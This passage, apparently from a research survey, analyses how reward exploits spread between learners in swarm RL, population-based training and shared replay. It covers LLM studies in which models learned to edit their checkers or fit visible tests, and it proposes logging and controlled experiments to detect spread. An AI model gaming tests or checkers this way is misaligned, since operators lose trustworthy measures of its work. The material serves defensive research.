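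Amico and colleagues come close to describing the spread of a particular behaviour when they explain why they dropped a separate reward for correct formatting. They say knowledge of the format spread through the swarm "almost immediately". They give no measurements, and each node could also have learned the format from its own rewards, because the checker credits only answers it can parse. They also say that one agent's "Aha moment" can spread, but they infer this from average rewards and do not follow any single discovery.

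Uptake also varied between models in a public trial with thousands of volunteers' nodes. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than alone. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. The nodes borrowed answers at random without discarding any, which may have diluted the useful ones.

### How much of a swarm's training one exploiting node supplies

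In the even split, four of a node's eight questions come from its seven peers. If all peers' groups were equally likely to survive the discarding step, one exploiting peer would supply 7.1% of the recipient's training questions, about 25 times the 0.28% share that one actor supplies in Ape-X.

The discarding step can raise this share. On hard questions, honest nodes often fail all eight attempts, and the step removes those groups. It keeps groups from a source that exploits on some attempts, because they contain both passes and failures. If the step keeps a quarter of honest peers' groups and all of the source's, the source supplies 40% of the pool the recipient draws from and 20% of the recipient's training questions.

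Once the source exploits on every attempt, it stops influencing the recipient. All eight of its answers pass, so each has an advantage of zero and the recipient discards the group, which would give no gradient even if it were kept. In SAPO, the risk is therefore greatest while the source is still learning the exploit and uses it inconsistently. An auditor who looks only at the finished source might see it exploit every time and wrongly conclude that the exploit had kept spreading.

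A system that mixes different models' answers in one group has no such cut-off. Even if the source always exploits, its answer still scores higher than the recipient's failed ones, so it keeps getting +2.65 for as long as the recipient cannot solve the problem.

### Models that imitated another model's hacks

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a model is affected by training on another model's rollouts when a small share of them contain hacks. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target and write it into a program, but it can also edit the program that checks the result. The training reward combines the result of this check with a basic reward for correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues separately test whether the model really solved the puzzle, and they define a hack as passing the check without solving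 it.

They collected 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as a team without access to the true result would do. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, were hacks that nobody had asked for or planted. They then trained smaller models on the whole set by supervised fine-tuning, and afterwards on new puzzles with GRPO.

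Two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight to reinforcement learning. Several of the others learned to hack when imitation came first. Their hacking rates started near zero and began to rise within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacking peaked at 80–90% of answers during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. As hacking rose, the models solved fewer problems honestly, and some abandoned solutions they had been able to find.

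The hacked examples evidently caused Qwen2.5-7B to hack. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Hack rates were lower in other recipients, staying near zero throughout in Llama 3.1-8B and under 20% in Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To test whether the small models had seen too few hacks to pick up the behavior, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama 3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three sets, getting there sooner when the share of hacks was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and reached 45–52% with the others.

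Llama 3.2-3B hacked far more after training on the 5% set than after training on the original set, even though the 5% set held fewer hacks (100 versus 190). For these small models, the share of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number, which makes exposure a sensible quantity to estimate. The comparison is not exact because the two sets also differed in total size, and Khalifa and colleagues note that other work on poisoned training data found the absolute number to be decisive.

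Written descriptions of an exploit may be enough to teach a model to use it. Hu and colleagues trained four models on synthetic documents containing facts about a testing environment, then trained them with GRPO on hard programming problems. All four learned to cheat the checker, although the instructions during GRPO never mentioned cheating.

### Whether the hacking carried over to new tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model judged which solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The hack rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after imitation and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after imitation and reached 17% after reinforcement learning.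 These figures are approximate because the judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

The models had disabled the check on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote code that fitted only the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit rewards rather than one technique. If so, a search for the source's exact exploit would miss part of the spread. However, both tasks involve programming with a checker, so the results do not show that the habit extends to other kinds of work.

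Evidence is mixed on whether training on reward hacks leads to wider misbehaviour. Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) deliberately used a dataset in which most demonstrations were hacks, and reports that hacking on harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o fine-tuned on reward-hacking answers with a version fine-tuned on honest ones. Both scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment, but an internal feature that the paper associates with a "toxic persona" was more active in the model trained on hacks. The paper treats this as a possible early warning.

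### How imitation differs from reinforcement on shared rollouts

These studies are only a partial guide to a swarm, because imitation and reinforcement learning learn differently from another model's answer. Imitation changes the weights in the direction ∇log π for every token of every example, which is a policy gradient with an advantage of 1 and no importance weight. If hacks are 1.2% of the examples, they make up about 1.2% of the updates, and a perfect imitator would hack 1.2% of the time.

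GRPO multiplies ∇log π by the advantage, so a rare hack can change the weights much more than its frequency would suggest. If a model hacks on 1.2% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at each problem, about 9% of the groups of eight will contain at least one hack. On problems that the model cannot otherwise solve, only those groups change the weights, and they all make hacking more likely. This would explain how Khalifa and colleagues' models could hack on almost no attempts at the start of reinforcement learning and on almost all of them by the end.

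In their experiment, the models received o4-mini's hacks only before reinforcement learning began, then amplified what they had picked up using only their own answers. In a swarm, models would keep receiving new examples of the exploit each round while reinforcement learning amplified it. No experiment has compared the two setups, though one would expect a swarm to adopt the exploit faster.

Two other differences could make a hack less likely to spread through a swarm than through imitation. An importance weight computed from the source's true probabilities would greatly reduce the effect of a borrowed hack, and imitation has no such weight. A recipient in a swarm also scores borrowed answers itself, so a hack that fails the recipient's checker gets a zero or negative advantage, whereas an imitator copies the hack whether or not it would earn any reward.

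### Honest answers that still teach hacking

Training on another model's answer may encourage hacking even if the answer contains no hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the wrong ones. It wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The experimenters used a language model and then a manual check to keep only honest solutions, which left 146 examples.

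They fine-tuned the same model on these examples, with and without the original instructions in the training prompt. Hacking decreased with the instructions, but without them it rose above its original level on new problems of the same kind. The solutions were honest, but the reasoning before them mentioned the tests in about half of the examples and included a stated intention to pass them in 32%.

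The same examples also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after this training, but still more than they did after training with the instructions left in. The effect on other models suggests that the visible reasoning carries at least part of the influence. Hidden statistical traces, which models sometimes absorb from text written by a copy of themselves, cannot be the whole explanation. The obvious test would be to train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, but nobody did this.

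A swarm could recreate these conditions by accident. If a source works under instructions that emphasize passing tests, and a recipient trains on the source's reasoning without seeing those instructions, a filter that checks only final answers would miss the influence. The evidence is thin, because the experimenters tested only one kind of task and a multiple-choice variant of it. They also doubt that the mechanism explains why leading models reward hack today.

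### How a hack on one problem changes others

A recipient that borrows hacks for some problems can later hack on others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack* with 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In some runs a model could write its own, weaker tests, and in others it could fit its code to a few visible examples. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half the answers are hacks.

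From these runs they built a simulator that keeps, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. When the learner reinforces a hack on problem j, the log-odds of hacking on problem i change roughly in proportion to

A · (uⱼ · vᵢ)

Here A is the group-relative advantage of the hack, the vector uⱼ describes how problem j affects others, and vᵢ describes how problem i responds. Another term amplifies or dampens the change problem i has already undergone. The simulator averages these effects over each batch, and Deng and colleagues fit the vectors to the recorded runs.

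The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median onset of hacking under eight new training set-ups with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each set-up. This is good evidence that hacking spreads between problems in a regular way, though it does not confirm the estimated effect of any particular problem on another.

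Less common hacks had the greatest effect on other problems. Where visible examples were the weak point, most false passes came from code that was just wrong. Answers clearly written to reproduce the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate training. Counting borrowed hacks therefore gives an incomplete picture of the risk, because a few hacks on influential problems can have more effect than many hacks on other problems.

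The model's initial hacking rate also predicted the onset poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, where few honest passes compete with the hacks, which agrees with the group arithmetic.

More attempts per problem could also make hacking start earlier. If a model hacks on 1% of attempts and otherwise fails, a group of 16 attempts contains a hack 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does 47% of the time. Even after accounting for a lone hack's smaller share of the larger group, the average push towards hacking is about 1.8 times as strong. Pooling several models' answers to the same problem would enlarge the group in the same way, and the effect would be greater if one of the models hacked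 often. Deng and colleagues trained each model on its own answers, so this extension to shared rollouts is untested.

### Hacks that pass between models without training

In Hu and colleagues' experiments with fixed weights, hacks spread through shared code, a shared memory of past submissions, and written plans. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied a hack on its first attempt. But when it had seen ten of the source's programs, and its first attempt failed and it could revise its code, it copied a hack about 25% of the time. Some chains of models kept hacking after the original source had left. Hu and colleagues show that a small share of hacks grows from one model to the next if k·θ/u is greater than 1, where k is the number of example programs, θ is the chance of producing a hack when exactly one example contains one, and u is the success rate without hacked examples. With five examples, a 10% chance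 of copying and a 40% success rate, k·θ/u is 1.25, so hacking spreads.

The output of such a chain can later become training data. A team that keeps every submission that passes the checker would also keep these hacks, as Khalifa and colleagues' filter kept o4-mini's. Training on them could then turn a temporary behavior into one stored in the next model's weights.

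## Judging how fast population-based training copies an exploit

Population-based training can spread an exploit from one agent to the rest of a population of 20 in about six rounds of copying, if the exploit earns the highest score. The recipient copies the source's whole network, so it performs the exploit as often as the source does from its next episode onwards. Importance weights don't reduce the transfer, and the recipient doesn't have to reconstruct the behaviour from recorded data. The *fitness*, the score that decides which agents copy which, matters most. The speeds below are calculated from published selection rules because nobody appears to have measured how fast an exploit spreads through such a population.

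### The training cycle

Each member of the population has its own network weights and its own *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that ordinary training leaves alone. In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, every member repeats four steps without waiting for the others:

1. It trains with its current hyperparameters.
2. It records its fitness, based on the rewards from its last 10 training episodes.
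3. Every 1 to 10 million steps, it compares its fitness with that of other members. If it is weak, it replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger member.
4. After copying, it changes the hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training.

In the PBT literature, "exploit" is the name of the third step, in which a member makes use of a better solution, and is unrelated to reward exploits.

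In the finish/loop example, copying immediately raises the recipient's probability of looping from 1% to 90%. The copy also includes the source's value estimates and its way of encoding memory, which separate learners could not get from each other's recordings. A PBT copy then generates its own data, unlike the copied networks that deteriorated in Ostrovski and colleagues' test.

A member that copies the exploit may still lose it later. In their Atari experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues saw some members' rewards drop sharply below their parent's after their hyperparameters changed, even late in training. A member that lost the exploit this way would fall in the ranking and could soon copy it again.

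### A takeover in six rounds

Under *truncation selection*, each member in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random member of the top 20%. In a population of 20, each of the bottom four copies one of the top four. Suppose one member has found the exploit, exploiters always rank highest, every copy keeps the exploit, and no other member discovers it on its own.

In the first round, each of the bottom four has a one in four chance of choosing the source, so the expected number of new exploiters is one. With two exploiters in the top four, the next round adds two more on average. From then on, exploiters fill the top four, so all four agents that copy in each round become exploiters. The expected number of exploiters therefore goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

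Chance matters mainly at the start. The probability that all four weak members fail to copy the source in the first round is (3/4)⁴, or 32%. This only delays the takeover, because a top-ranked member is never overwritten. Including such delays, the takeover takes about 6.6 rounds on average.

A larger population gives little protection. With 80 members, the same calculation gives eight rounds, because the exploiters double in number until they fill the top fifth and then gain another fifth of the population each round. On Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues trained each agent for 250 million steps, which allows at least 25 rounds, so six rounds would take at most about a quarter of the run.

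The operator may end up with the exploit even if no other member copies it. PBT returns the member with the highest fitness at the end of training, which would be the one that found the exploit.

It is also normal for one agent's descendants to take over a population when there is no exploit. When Jaderberg and colleagues traced which agents had copied which in an Atari population, all the final agents descended from one initial agent, although some other lines lasted a long time. A common ancestor is therefore not a sign of an exploit, but a record of the copies helps an operator decide how far to roll back.

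### How tournaments and significance tests change the speed

Copying speed differs under other selection rules. In a *binary tournament*, each member draws one other member at random and copies it if that member has higher fitness. SEARL, described in *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Franke, Köhler and colleagues, 2020), refills the whole population every generation. It keeps the best member and fills each of the other 19 places with the best of three members drawn at random.

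| Selection rule, 20 members | Expected number of exploiters, from the start | Chance of no copy in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, bottom four copy top four | 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 32% |
| Binary tournament | 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 17, 20 | 36% |
| SEARL's tournament of three | 1, 4, 10, 18, 20 | 5% |

SEARL's rule copies an exploit faster because it refills nearly every place in the population and gives a rare top scorer several chances to win each one. However, SEARL then randomly changes each selected member, for example by adding noise to its weights or replacing its network's activation function. Some of these changes could break the exploit, and the table does not account for that.

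A significance test makes copying more selective. Jaderberg and colleagues also used a rule in which a member compares its last 10 episodes with those of a random partner. It copies the partner only if the partner's average reward is higher and the difference passes Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

A large, reliable exploit passes the test easily. If the source loops in 9 of its 10 episodes and the recipient in none, their averages are 4.6 and 1, and the difference is nine times its standard error. The exploit then spreads about as fast as it would in a binary tournament. A member that loops on 3% of visits would seldom pass against one that loops on 1%, because most samples of 10 episodes contain no loops.

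A longer window would make that small difference detectable. In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) trained nine agents at a time and let them copy weights after every 30,000 episodes. The t-test covered the last 3,000 episodes, with a threshold of p < 0.05. Over that many episodes, the expected difference between looping 3% and 1% of the time is about 5.5 standard errors, so the weaker exploit would usually spread too. It would need about five rounds, or 150,000 episodes per agent, to take over all nine agents. A long window makes each round slower but lets selection act on an exploit that an agent has barely begun to learn.

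### Copying weights, hyperparameters or both

Jaderberg and colleagues tested which part of the copy accounts for PBT's gains. They trained populations of 20 agents on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of tasks in a simulated 3D world. The baseline was 20 agents with random hyperparameters and no copying.

| Level | No copying | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
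| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe arena | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters gave the best score on three of the four levels. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that copying good weights helps somewhat by itself and that copying both works best. The results on individual levels are less clear about weights alone, which beat the baseline on two levels and fell below it on the other two.

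Copying the weights alone is enough to spread an exploit. Stepleton and colleagues' version of PBT copied only the weights, and each recipient kept its own hyperparameters, so an exploit could spread as completely as under full PBT.

Copying only hyperparameters transfers no behaviour, but it can make a recipient more likely to find the exploit independently, for example if the source found it because of a large bonus for varied actions. Several members might then discover the same exploit within a few rounds, which would look on a reward chart as if the exploit had been copied.

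### Whether a longer view of performance slows an exploit

PBT ranks members by their current performance, so it favours changes that bring immediate gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) shows how this can harm final performance, using the learning rate as an example. Lowering the rate usually improves performance at once, so PBT lowers it early, and the network ends up worse than it would have with a later reduction. On ImageNet, a standard image classification task, PBT's schedules gave 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

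Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group selects on current performance, as in ordinary PBT. The other groups, called parents, select on how fast a member improves. Workers called evaluators measure this by copying a parent member's weights and training them with the best hyperparameters from the next group down. If a statistical test at the 1% level shows the evaluator improving faster than that group's best member, the best member copies the evaluator's weights. FIRE PBT's hyperparameter schedules reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet. In three experiments per method, FIRE PBT also learned faster than PBT and reached higher rewards when controlling two simulated walking bodies.

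Unlike the gain from a premature cut in the learning rate, an exploit's logged reward can stay high indefinitely, so measuring logged reward over a longer period does not help selection reject the exploit. FIRE PBT's rules could still slow its spread, depending on where it first appears.

If a member of the greedy group finds the exploit, it spreads within that group at about the usual speed. Weights pass only from parent groups to the groups below them, so the parent groups stay free of the exploit until one of their own members finds it. This does little to keep the exploit out of the final result, because the run's best network comes from the greedy group.

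A parent member that finds the exploit has high fitness under FIRE PBT's rule while it is still learning the exploit, because its reward is climbing steeply. Once it has mastered the exploit, its reward is high but flat. The rule compares two members' rates of improvement over the range of performance they share, and an exploiter that always scores 5 shares no range with members that score about 1. Its comparisons would then be near zero, which would rank it around the middle. An evaluator training the exploiter's weights would also stop without passing them on.

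FIRE PBT might therefore limit the spread of an exploit that reaches its full payoff before an evaluator starts measuring, but not one that improves gradually. This follows from the published rules, but Dalibard and Jaderberg did not test it. If the greedy group already has the exploit, the same rule would work against weights without it, because an evaluator without the exploit never reaches the range of scores of the agents that use it and so cannot replace them.

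### Fitness decides which behaviour spreads

In PBT, the fitness can differ from the reward used in training. Jaderberg and colleagues designed PBT to select on the measure that people care about rather than the objective that training improves. For machine translation, they selected on BLEU, which compares a translation with human reference translations. For image generation, they selected on one automatic quality score and reported a related one, to avoid overfitting the reported measure. In their reinforcement learning experiments, however, the fitness was the training reward, so an exploit that raised the reward would also have raised the fitness.

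In the finish/loop example, the member that found the exploit ranks first if selection uses logged reward but last if it uses intended reward. In the second case, it overwrites itself at the next round with a copy of a member that doesn't use the exploit.

Selecting on a separate fitness measure removes the exploit only until honest members rediscover it, because training between rounds still follows the logged reward. Truncation selection can replace four of 20 members per round. If each honest member has less than a 20% chance of learning the exploit between rounds, selection can remove exploiters about as fast as they appear. At 30%, about 11 of the 20 would be exploiting at each comparison. Rounds that last millions of steps give members plenty of time to learn an easy exploit, so a separate fitness measure works best against exploits that are hard to find.

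Reward clipping can create the opposite problem, in which copying spreads a behaviour that training did not favour. Clipping removes the learner's reward advantage for "loop", but if the fitness uses the unclipped score, population-based training still ranks a member that happens to loop more often above the rest and copies it.

A separate measure for selection can be practical even if it is slow or involves people, because selection needs only one score per member per round, while training needs a reward for every step. Checking 10 episodes from each of 20 members in each of 25 rounds would take 5,000 episodes. The measure has to be independent of the faulty reward, because extra evaluation episodes run with the same reward code would give the exploit the same high score. Selection would remove only the exploits that the new measure catches and would still copy those it misses.

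### The Q*bert bug

Evolution strategies, which train a network without computing gradients, provide a well-documented case of selection on game score favouring an exploit. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used them to train networks to play eight Atari games. In each iteration, they made 798 copies of one network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and let each copy play one episode. They then moved the original weights towards a weighted average of the 50 copies with the highest game scores.

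In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the episode's time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

The bug apparently turned up in one of three five-hour training runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how many runs found it, but the final networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 episodes each, and only the first average is high enough to include scores near a million. None of three comparison runs with a different evolution strategy averaged more than 12,775. The network that had learned the bug did not trigger it reliably, and scored low in 22 of its 30 test episodes.

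Another Q*bert network learned to lure an enemy into following the player off a platform. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, and the network repeated the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards or end an episode at the first death, and both choices made this exploit more rewarding.

An evolution strategy of this kind blends an exploit with other behaviour, whereas PBT would copy the exploiting network intact. The best of the 798 copies contributes about 8% of the weighted average, no matter how far its score exceeds the others.

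How fast PBT copied the Q*bert bug would depend on the selection rule. Suppose a member triggers the bug in eight of 30 episodes on average. Its last 10 episodes include at least one success 95% of the time, and one success raises its average score to about 100,000, far above the best run without the bug. Truncation selection would therefore nearly always rank it first. A t-test at the 5% level is much stricter because the scores vary so much. To pass, the member would need at least four successes in 10 episodes, which happens in about 26% of samples. A significance test can therefore considerably slow the spread of an erratic exploit, while hardly affecting a reliable one.

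### When a discarded member's data outlives it

Some systems both copy weights and share a replay buffer, as Schmitt and colleagues did when they added PBT to LASER. In these systems, selection can remove an exploit from the population, and agents can later relearn it from the shared data.

*Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) introduced an early system of this type, evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL). A population of ten networks evolves through selection and random changes to their weights. A separate agent learns by gradient descent from a buffer that holds every member's transitions. At regular intervals, this agent's weights replace those of the weakest member.

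An exploit found by one evolving member can thus reach the learning agent as data and return to the population as weights. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the interval between replacements controls how fast information flows from the learning agent to the population. A longer interval would slow the exploit's return but would not keep it out of the buffer, because all members' transitions go there.

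Khadka and Tumer see selection as a safeguard, since a good policy from the learning agent survives in the population and a bad one dies out. But when fitness is the logged reward, an exploiting policy counts as good. They also describe selection as an implicit form of prioritisation, because successful members survive and fill the buffer with experience from high-scoring episodes. In SEARL, where all members learn from one shared memory, the expected takeover would raise the exploiters' share of new data from 5% to 19%, then 52%, then 91% over three generations. Members that have not yet copied the exploit would therefore train on more and more examples of it.

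SEARL stores each member's evaluation episodes before it selects the next generation, so a member that is removed has already passed on its experience. In Franke and colleagues' main experiments, 20 agents added at least 5,000 transitions per generation, about 250 from each. If the memory held a million transitions and discarded the oldest first, a removed member's data could stay for up to 200 generations. Its 250 transitions could make up 0.5% of the memory after the first 10 generations, but only 0.025% once the memory was full.

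This weakens the protection from a separate fitness measure. Selection on the intended outcome would remove the agent that found the exploit, but its transitions would keep their high logged rewards, and the remaining agents would keep learning from them. The agents in Franke and colleagues' main experiments used TD3, a value-based method for continuous control, so no importance weight would reduce the removed agent's influence.

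The shared memory influences what SEARL's agents learn. When Franke and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, performance fell most without shared replay. The full system reached the same rewards as PBT with up to 10 times fewer environment steps. Some of this gain comes from each agent having more data, and the experiments did not track any single behaviour from one agent to another.

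Shared data can also harm the learner. Zheng and Cheng (2023), in *Rethinking Population-assisted Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied ERL-style systems on simulated robots and found that population data could make training unstable and lower performance. The harm occurred when the population's actions differed considerably from the learner's. They show that if a fraction α of the data comes from the population, the learner's policy update effectively multiplies the value of a state by

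1 + α(ρ − 1)

where ρ is how often the population visits that state relative to the learner. Suppose that a source supplies 10% of the data and enters the side room 50 times as often as the learner. The update then gives states in that room 5.9 times their normal influence. The same mismatch that harms learning elsewhere can therefore direct more training to the place where the exploit is available.

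Zheng and Cheng's remedy limits exposure to an exploit by keeping the learner's own experience and the population's in separate buffers and mixing them at a fixed ratio. If 30% of each batch came from the population and one of its 10 members supplied only exploit data, the exploit would make up about 3% of the batch. However, the learner's own fresh data also makes learning more stable, so the learner may make better use of the exploit samples it draws. *Evolutionary Strategy Guided Reinforcement Learning via MultiBuffer Communication* (2023) also uses several buffers, because a single one can hold an unbalanced mix of good and bad trajectories. If trajectories are classed as good by their logged reward, exploit rollouts will be classed as good too.

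An agent can also move towards the best member without copying it. *Population-Guided Parallel Policy Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Park and Sung, 2020) trains several learners on one shared buffer and adds a term to each learner's objective that draws its policy towards the best one. In the finish/loop example, a recipient would shift gradually from 1% towards 90% looping instead of jumping there. This gives an operator more time to notice the change, but the best policy and the shared data both put pressure on the recipient.

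## Testing whether an exploit spread or was found independently

Two agents that use the same exploit may each have found it alone, because the same faulty reward code rewards both. The main sign of spread is that a recipient's value or probability for the exploit rose before the recipient had ever performed it, which can be visible in training logs. To establish that sharing caused the adoption, an operator has to plant the exploit in one actor and compare recipients that share different things with that actor. Both methods depend on recognising the exploit reliably, which automated detectors often fail to do.

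### What to record

The log has to link each recipient's training samples to the actors that produced them.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Actor, environment copy and weight version behind each transition | Who performed the exploit first, and with which policy |
| Whether the action was a random exploratory move | Whether the actor preferred the exploit or stumbled on it |
| Keys of the samples each learner draws, with the time | When each recipient first trained on the exploit |
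| Value or probability of the exploit in fixed test states, at every checkpoint | Whether the recipient's estimate rose before it first performed the exploit |
| Parent and time of every weight copy | Whether the exploit arrived with a copied network |

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) kept a log of this kind in *D'BEAST* for a simulated car that learned by Q-learning with a table of values. Each entry holds the transition, the step size, the training episode and step, a label for events such as collisions, and whether the learner or a teaching program chose the action. The log and the starting table are enough to rebuild the trained table exactly. Exact reconstruction would be much harder in a distributed system with neural networks, but such a system can keep similar records with little storage. At Ape-X's rate of about 9,700 samples a second, an eight-byte key for each sample takes up 6.7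 gigabytes a day.

The operator should also keep the rollouts after the buffer discards them. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied how a language model picks up a planted behaviour, but the training logs held only hashes of the model's answers. Part of the analysis therefore had to use newly generated answers instead of the ones that had trained the model.

### Whether the estimate rose first

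In the finish/loop example, when a Q-learner adopts "loop" from shared data, its estimate for "loop" climbs from 0 to 1.36 over three shared samples before it loops for the first time. When a learner finds the exploit alone, the estimate stays near 0 until a random move happens to be "loop", and rises afterwards. The exploratory-move flag therefore gives a quick check. If a recipient's first loop was not flagged as exploratory, something had already raised its estimate.

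A rise in a network's value for "loop" need not come from the source's exploit data. Updates on similar states can also raise it, even without any "loop" samples. The operator needs the same curve from an isolated learner to know how much drift to expect.

The order of events is less informative when the recipient learns slowly. A policy-gradient recipient with full importance weighting starts at a 1% chance of looping and reaches only about 1.6% after 100 average updates on the source's data. It has a 63% chance of looping at least once in 100 visits of its own. Its first loop will therefore often come before any visible rise in its chance of looping, even if the source's data is contributing to that rise.

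In a system like Ape-X, all actors run one network, so the operator should instead count how many actors supplied exploit records before the network switched to the exploit. If nearly all the records came from one actor, the exploit probably spread from a single discovery. If they came from forty actors, random exploration probably finds the exploit easily. In population-based training, a jump in looping when a member copies another's weights suggests that the exploit came with those weights, while a gradual rise after a member's own first success suggests independent discovery.

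### Planting the exploit

Logs record the order of events, but an experiment gives better evidence of cause. The source should be a script that performs the exploit at a fixed rate, so that exposure does not depend on luck. It should also store its true action probabilities. Recipients start from weights that do not favour the exploit, and the arms of the experiment differ in what recipients receive.

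| Arm | What the recipient receives | What its adoption rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Only its own experience | Independent discovery |
| Full sharing | All the source's records as well | Discovery and spread together |
| Exploit removed | The source's records without the exploit transitions | Discovery helped by the source's other data |
| Intended rewards | All the source's records, with the exploit's reward corrected | Influence of the recorded behaviour without its payoff |
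| Copied weights | The source's network | Whether the exploit survives copying and further training |
| Exploit disabled | All the source's records, but the exploit pays nothing in the recipient's own environment | Learning from data alone |

For the copied-weights arm, the source has to be a trained network that performs the exploit, because a script has no weights to copy.

Comparing full sharing with the exploit-removed arm shows the effect of the exploit records. Comparing it only with isolation is not enough, because shared data also changes what else the recipient learns and which states it visits. R2D3's actors, for example, found their sensor bug after demonstrations that did not use the bug had led them to the sensor.

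Removing records also leaves the recipient with less data, so another arm should remove the same number of random records. Nautiyal used this control in an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and gave some answers a bonus if they contained a nonsense word. The experiment counted how many of 20 prompts containing a trigger led the model to produce that word. Retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the count by seven, three and six in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference in any run. A short round of supervised training had already taught the model the association between the trigger and the word, so the experiment measured only how reinforcement learning strengthened an existing behaviour.

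Correcting the rewards, as the intended-rewards arm does, has a different effect from removing the records, because a "loop" record with a reward of 0 is evidence against looping. If a recipient later loops by chance and earns 5, the corrected records lower its estimate of the reward for looping. If they outnumber the recipient's own "loop" records by more than four to one, the average stays below the reward of 1 for "finish". Irfan and colleagues found how much the two changes can differ when they replayed a car's training log either without the updates for bad events, such as leaving the road, or with those updates but without their penalties. On a circuit without obstacles, the original policy reached the goal from all 40 starting positions, the policy trained without the bad events from 27, and the policy trained with the events but without the penalties from 9.

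If the exploit is disabled in a recipient's own environment, the recipient can learn only from the source's records that the exploit earns reward. A Q-learner that has just switched to "loop" stops after three unrewarded attempts, so the operator should record when adoption starts as well as whether it lasts. If recipients start to loop equally often in this arm and under full sharing, but continue only under full sharing, they learned the exploit from the shared data and kept using it because of their own rewards.

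A recipient that never adopts the exploit may be learning badly from another agent's data. In the experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, passive agents learned badly from batches that were good enough for their active partners. As a check, the source agent can also demonstrate a rare behaviour that earns a genuine reward. If recipients do not pick up that behaviour either, their failure to adopt the exploit is weak evidence about its risk.

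Work on language models suggests three refinements. The first is to repeat the test with a source that does not hack, as Hu and colleagues did. Their coding models hacked on at most 1% of problems when a clean model wrote the plans, but the rate reached 41% for one coder when a model trained to hack wrote them. The second is to vary where the exploit appears to come from. Vaid presented a planted cheat as either a teammate's submission or the agent's own earlier attempt. The third is to compare different planted shares, since *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which planted malicious text among language models that trained together, found that uptake can depend on the share.

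### How many runs the comparison needs

In a hypothetical experiment, 2 of 20 isolated recipients adopt the exploit, compared with 11 of 20 under full sharing. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this unlikely if sharing had no effect and the 13 adoptions fell at random among the 40 runs. The probability of two or fewer adoptions in the isolated arm would be 0.0029. The opposite imbalance is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.006. Multiplying it by five to correct for comparing five arms with the isolated one still gives only about 0.03.

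Sharing raised the adoption rate by an estimated 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 65. If sharing does not prevent independent discovery, about 2 of the 11 adoptions would have happened anyway and about 9 were due to sharing. The operator cannot tell which ones from the counts, and still needs the logs to judge an individual case.

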